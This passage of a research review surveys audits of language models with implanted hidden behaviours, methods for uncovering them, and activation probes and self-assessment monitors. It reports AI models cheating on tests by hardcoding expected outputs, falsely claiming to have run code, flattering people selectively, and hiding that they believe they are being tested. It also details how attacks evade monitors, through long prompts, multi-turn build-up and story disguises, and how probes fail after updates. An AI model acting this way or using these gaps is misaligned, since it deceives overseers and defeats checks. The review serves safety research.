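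Other texts brought out other beliefs. Multilingual text raised the scores of colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that mention colours. Maths problems raised the scores of words for odds, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. This fits the idea that a behaviour learned alongside others appears mainly where it is relevant.

However, Kocher and colleagues had the list of 52 beliefs, so they could match "chocolate" to one of them. An auditor without the list would learn only that something involving chocolate had changed.

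None of these studies varied the number of other tasks. The mixing experiment varied the amount of unrelated text, and the model with 52 beliefs had no comparison model with only one of them. To isolate the effect of number, researchers would have to implant the same behaviour equally strongly alongside one, ten and a hundred others, and measure how often auditors find it. There is evidence that mixing in unrelated text hides a behaviour from some methods, but none yet that adding more tasks does.

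### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Whether an audit succeeds also depends heavily on how the model learned its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations on AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from conversations that demonstrated it. Every model then received weaker or stronger training that made it less likely to disclose the behaviour.

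An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Averaged over the sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models trained on documents with the weaker form of the later training, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, models trained on demonstrations with the stronger form.

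The models trained on demonstrations were also trained on an equal number of ordinary conversations, mixed in with the demonstrations, while those trained on documents had only documents about the behaviour. This fits the mixing experiment, but the two groups also differed in the format of their training data. Format clearly mattered for the most successful tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text. With this tool, the agent succeeded in about 87% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on raw text. The tool helped much less with models trained on conversations.

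Across all 56 models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. Tools that use the model's activations helped less. On average, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations and then given the weaker later training, and slightly lowered success in every group given the stronger later training.

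The activations sometimes contained signs of the behaviour even when the agent failed to identify it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found active features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent still didn't guess the behaviour. In other cases it used such clues well. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the features. A tool intended to make models more honest lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

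The agent also had trouble finding behaviours that rarely appear. It found flattery easily by chatting, because flattery appears in ordinary answers. But one model gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting, and none of the tools that use activations helped. It found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model then invented users who worked at Anthropic.

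Sheshadri and colleagues caution that all 56 models were narrowly fine-tuned, which may make them easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour developed gradually during broad training. The low success rates on the hardest group are therefore worrying, because audits of such a model could succeed even less often, and the high rates on the easiest group offer less reassurance.

### Learning speed as a clue

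Hetherington and Seidenberg took quick relearning as a sign that an old task had survived in a network's weights. A method from November 2026 uses the same principle to look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare situations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a random fraction of the weights that fine-tuning would normally change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need fewer adjustable weights to show it everywhere. They measured this with the ratio

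R = (behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

A model that scores 6 with a tenth of its weights and 8 with all of them has an R of 0.75. A single value means little because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. The auditor therefore compares it with the values for the same behaviour in other models or for other behaviours in the same model.

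Kane and colleagues first trained five pairs of models. In each pair, one model had a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. The other didn't have the habit. Ten kinds of prompt designed to draw out the habit produced it about equally often in both models. After fine-tuning 5% of the weights, the model with the habit showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. For most habits, the gap was largest when 3–10% of the weights could change. The models learned nothing when too few weights could change, and both learned the habit easily when too many could.

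The method also separated seven AuditBench behaviours from the original model, even though the examples were only related to each behaviour. For the model that opposed AI regulation, for instance, the examples were arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly. The seven behaviours were favourable cases, because Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

Some of the results concern behaviours that nobody implanted. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, though prompts that trigger this are hard to find without an extensive search. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. This comparison may make the method look better than it is. Companies train models specifically not to insult users or recommend drugs, which could make these behaviours slow to learn whether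 or not the model has a hidden tendency towards them.

The experiments on Gemma 3 27B are less open to this objection. This model already sounds distressed after several turns of some conversations. It needed fewer weights to learn to sound distressed everywhere than to learn either of two harmless habits, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. It also needed a smaller share of its weights to learn this than two other models that don't have the tendency.

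To use this method, an auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. An auditor might be able to use *Diff Mining* to find a subject, then use this method to test guesses about it. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Probes on a deployed model

Monitoring offers a different test of whether a model's many tasks obscure what it is doing, because companies now run probes on general-purpose models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google then deployed.

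The simplest was a linear probe that scores every token and averages the scores. The one they selected for further tests is a small neural network that averages the scores within each window of ten tokens, giving more weight to some tokens than others, and keeps the highest average. The table compares their errors with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify each request. All figures are percentages:

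| Input | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Short harmless requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short harmless questions about security | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Very long harmless requests | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Very long attacks | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
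| Attacks with known tricks for evading safeguards | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks that a language model rewrote as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe recognised most short attacks but almost no long ones. The monitored model was the same in both cases, so noise from its overlapping features can't be the main reason for the difference. The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code. A 90-token request makes up one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so averaging scores across the prompt dilutes the request's score accordingly.

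Taking the highest-scoring window avoids this dilution, but it gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. Another probe, which kept the highest single scores, gave false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe avoided both problems, although neither it nor the linear probe had been trained on long inputs. It also handled the known tricks well, which were absent from its training data, but missed more than 40% of the attacks disguised as stories.

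Even a low rate of false alarms is a burden when attacks are rare. In a million short requests containing 100 attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe as a first stage, which classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

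It is encouraging that a probe that needs so little compute works at all on a model with so many other abilities. But detecting a user's request for help with an attack is easier than detecting something about the model's own intentions, because the request is in the text and the model has to interpret it to answer or refuse.

### When the model or the wording changes

Designers normally set a probe's threshold once, but the developer may later train the model on something else. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that even harmless updates can change how often the probe raises a false alarm, though they hardly changed its ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

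An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and the threshold is set to give a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to about 3.4%. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, and a developer who checked only the ranking would not notice the problem.

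The remedy takes fairly little work: the developer runs a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model and estimates the new rate of false alarms at the old threshold. This detected most of the damaging updates, while a check on the ranking missed most of them. A general test for any change in the activations also detected most, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates too.

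So further learning can disturb a monitor without hiding the signal it uses. This is milder than the effect of fine-tuning on refusals, which can remove the behaviour itself.

Small changes in wording can also make a probe less reliable. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply changes the direction of the activations at the misspelt token, but that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe that uses only the last token of a prompt is therefore particularly at risk from a typo near the end, even when the model interprets the request correctly.

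### Monitoring the model's own behaviour

Other monitors detect what the model is doing rather than what the user wants. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found a clear signal in the activations when a model does this. These probes are more relevant to learned misbehaviour than probes for users' requests, although reward hacking is a known problem with examples to train the probes on.

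A monitor can use a model's written self-assessments instead of its activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write a short safety assessment after each of its answers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which makes its own mistakes. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It is better suited to detecting misuse by users than misconduct by the model, because a model that was hiding something could leave it out of the assessment.

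*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to work without knowing in advance what to look for. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours more informative descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Agents with this tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

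However, the training does not directly reward a description for being true. Any wording works if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

Anthropic now considers it more urgent to monitor models' activations directly, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful to a monitor (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
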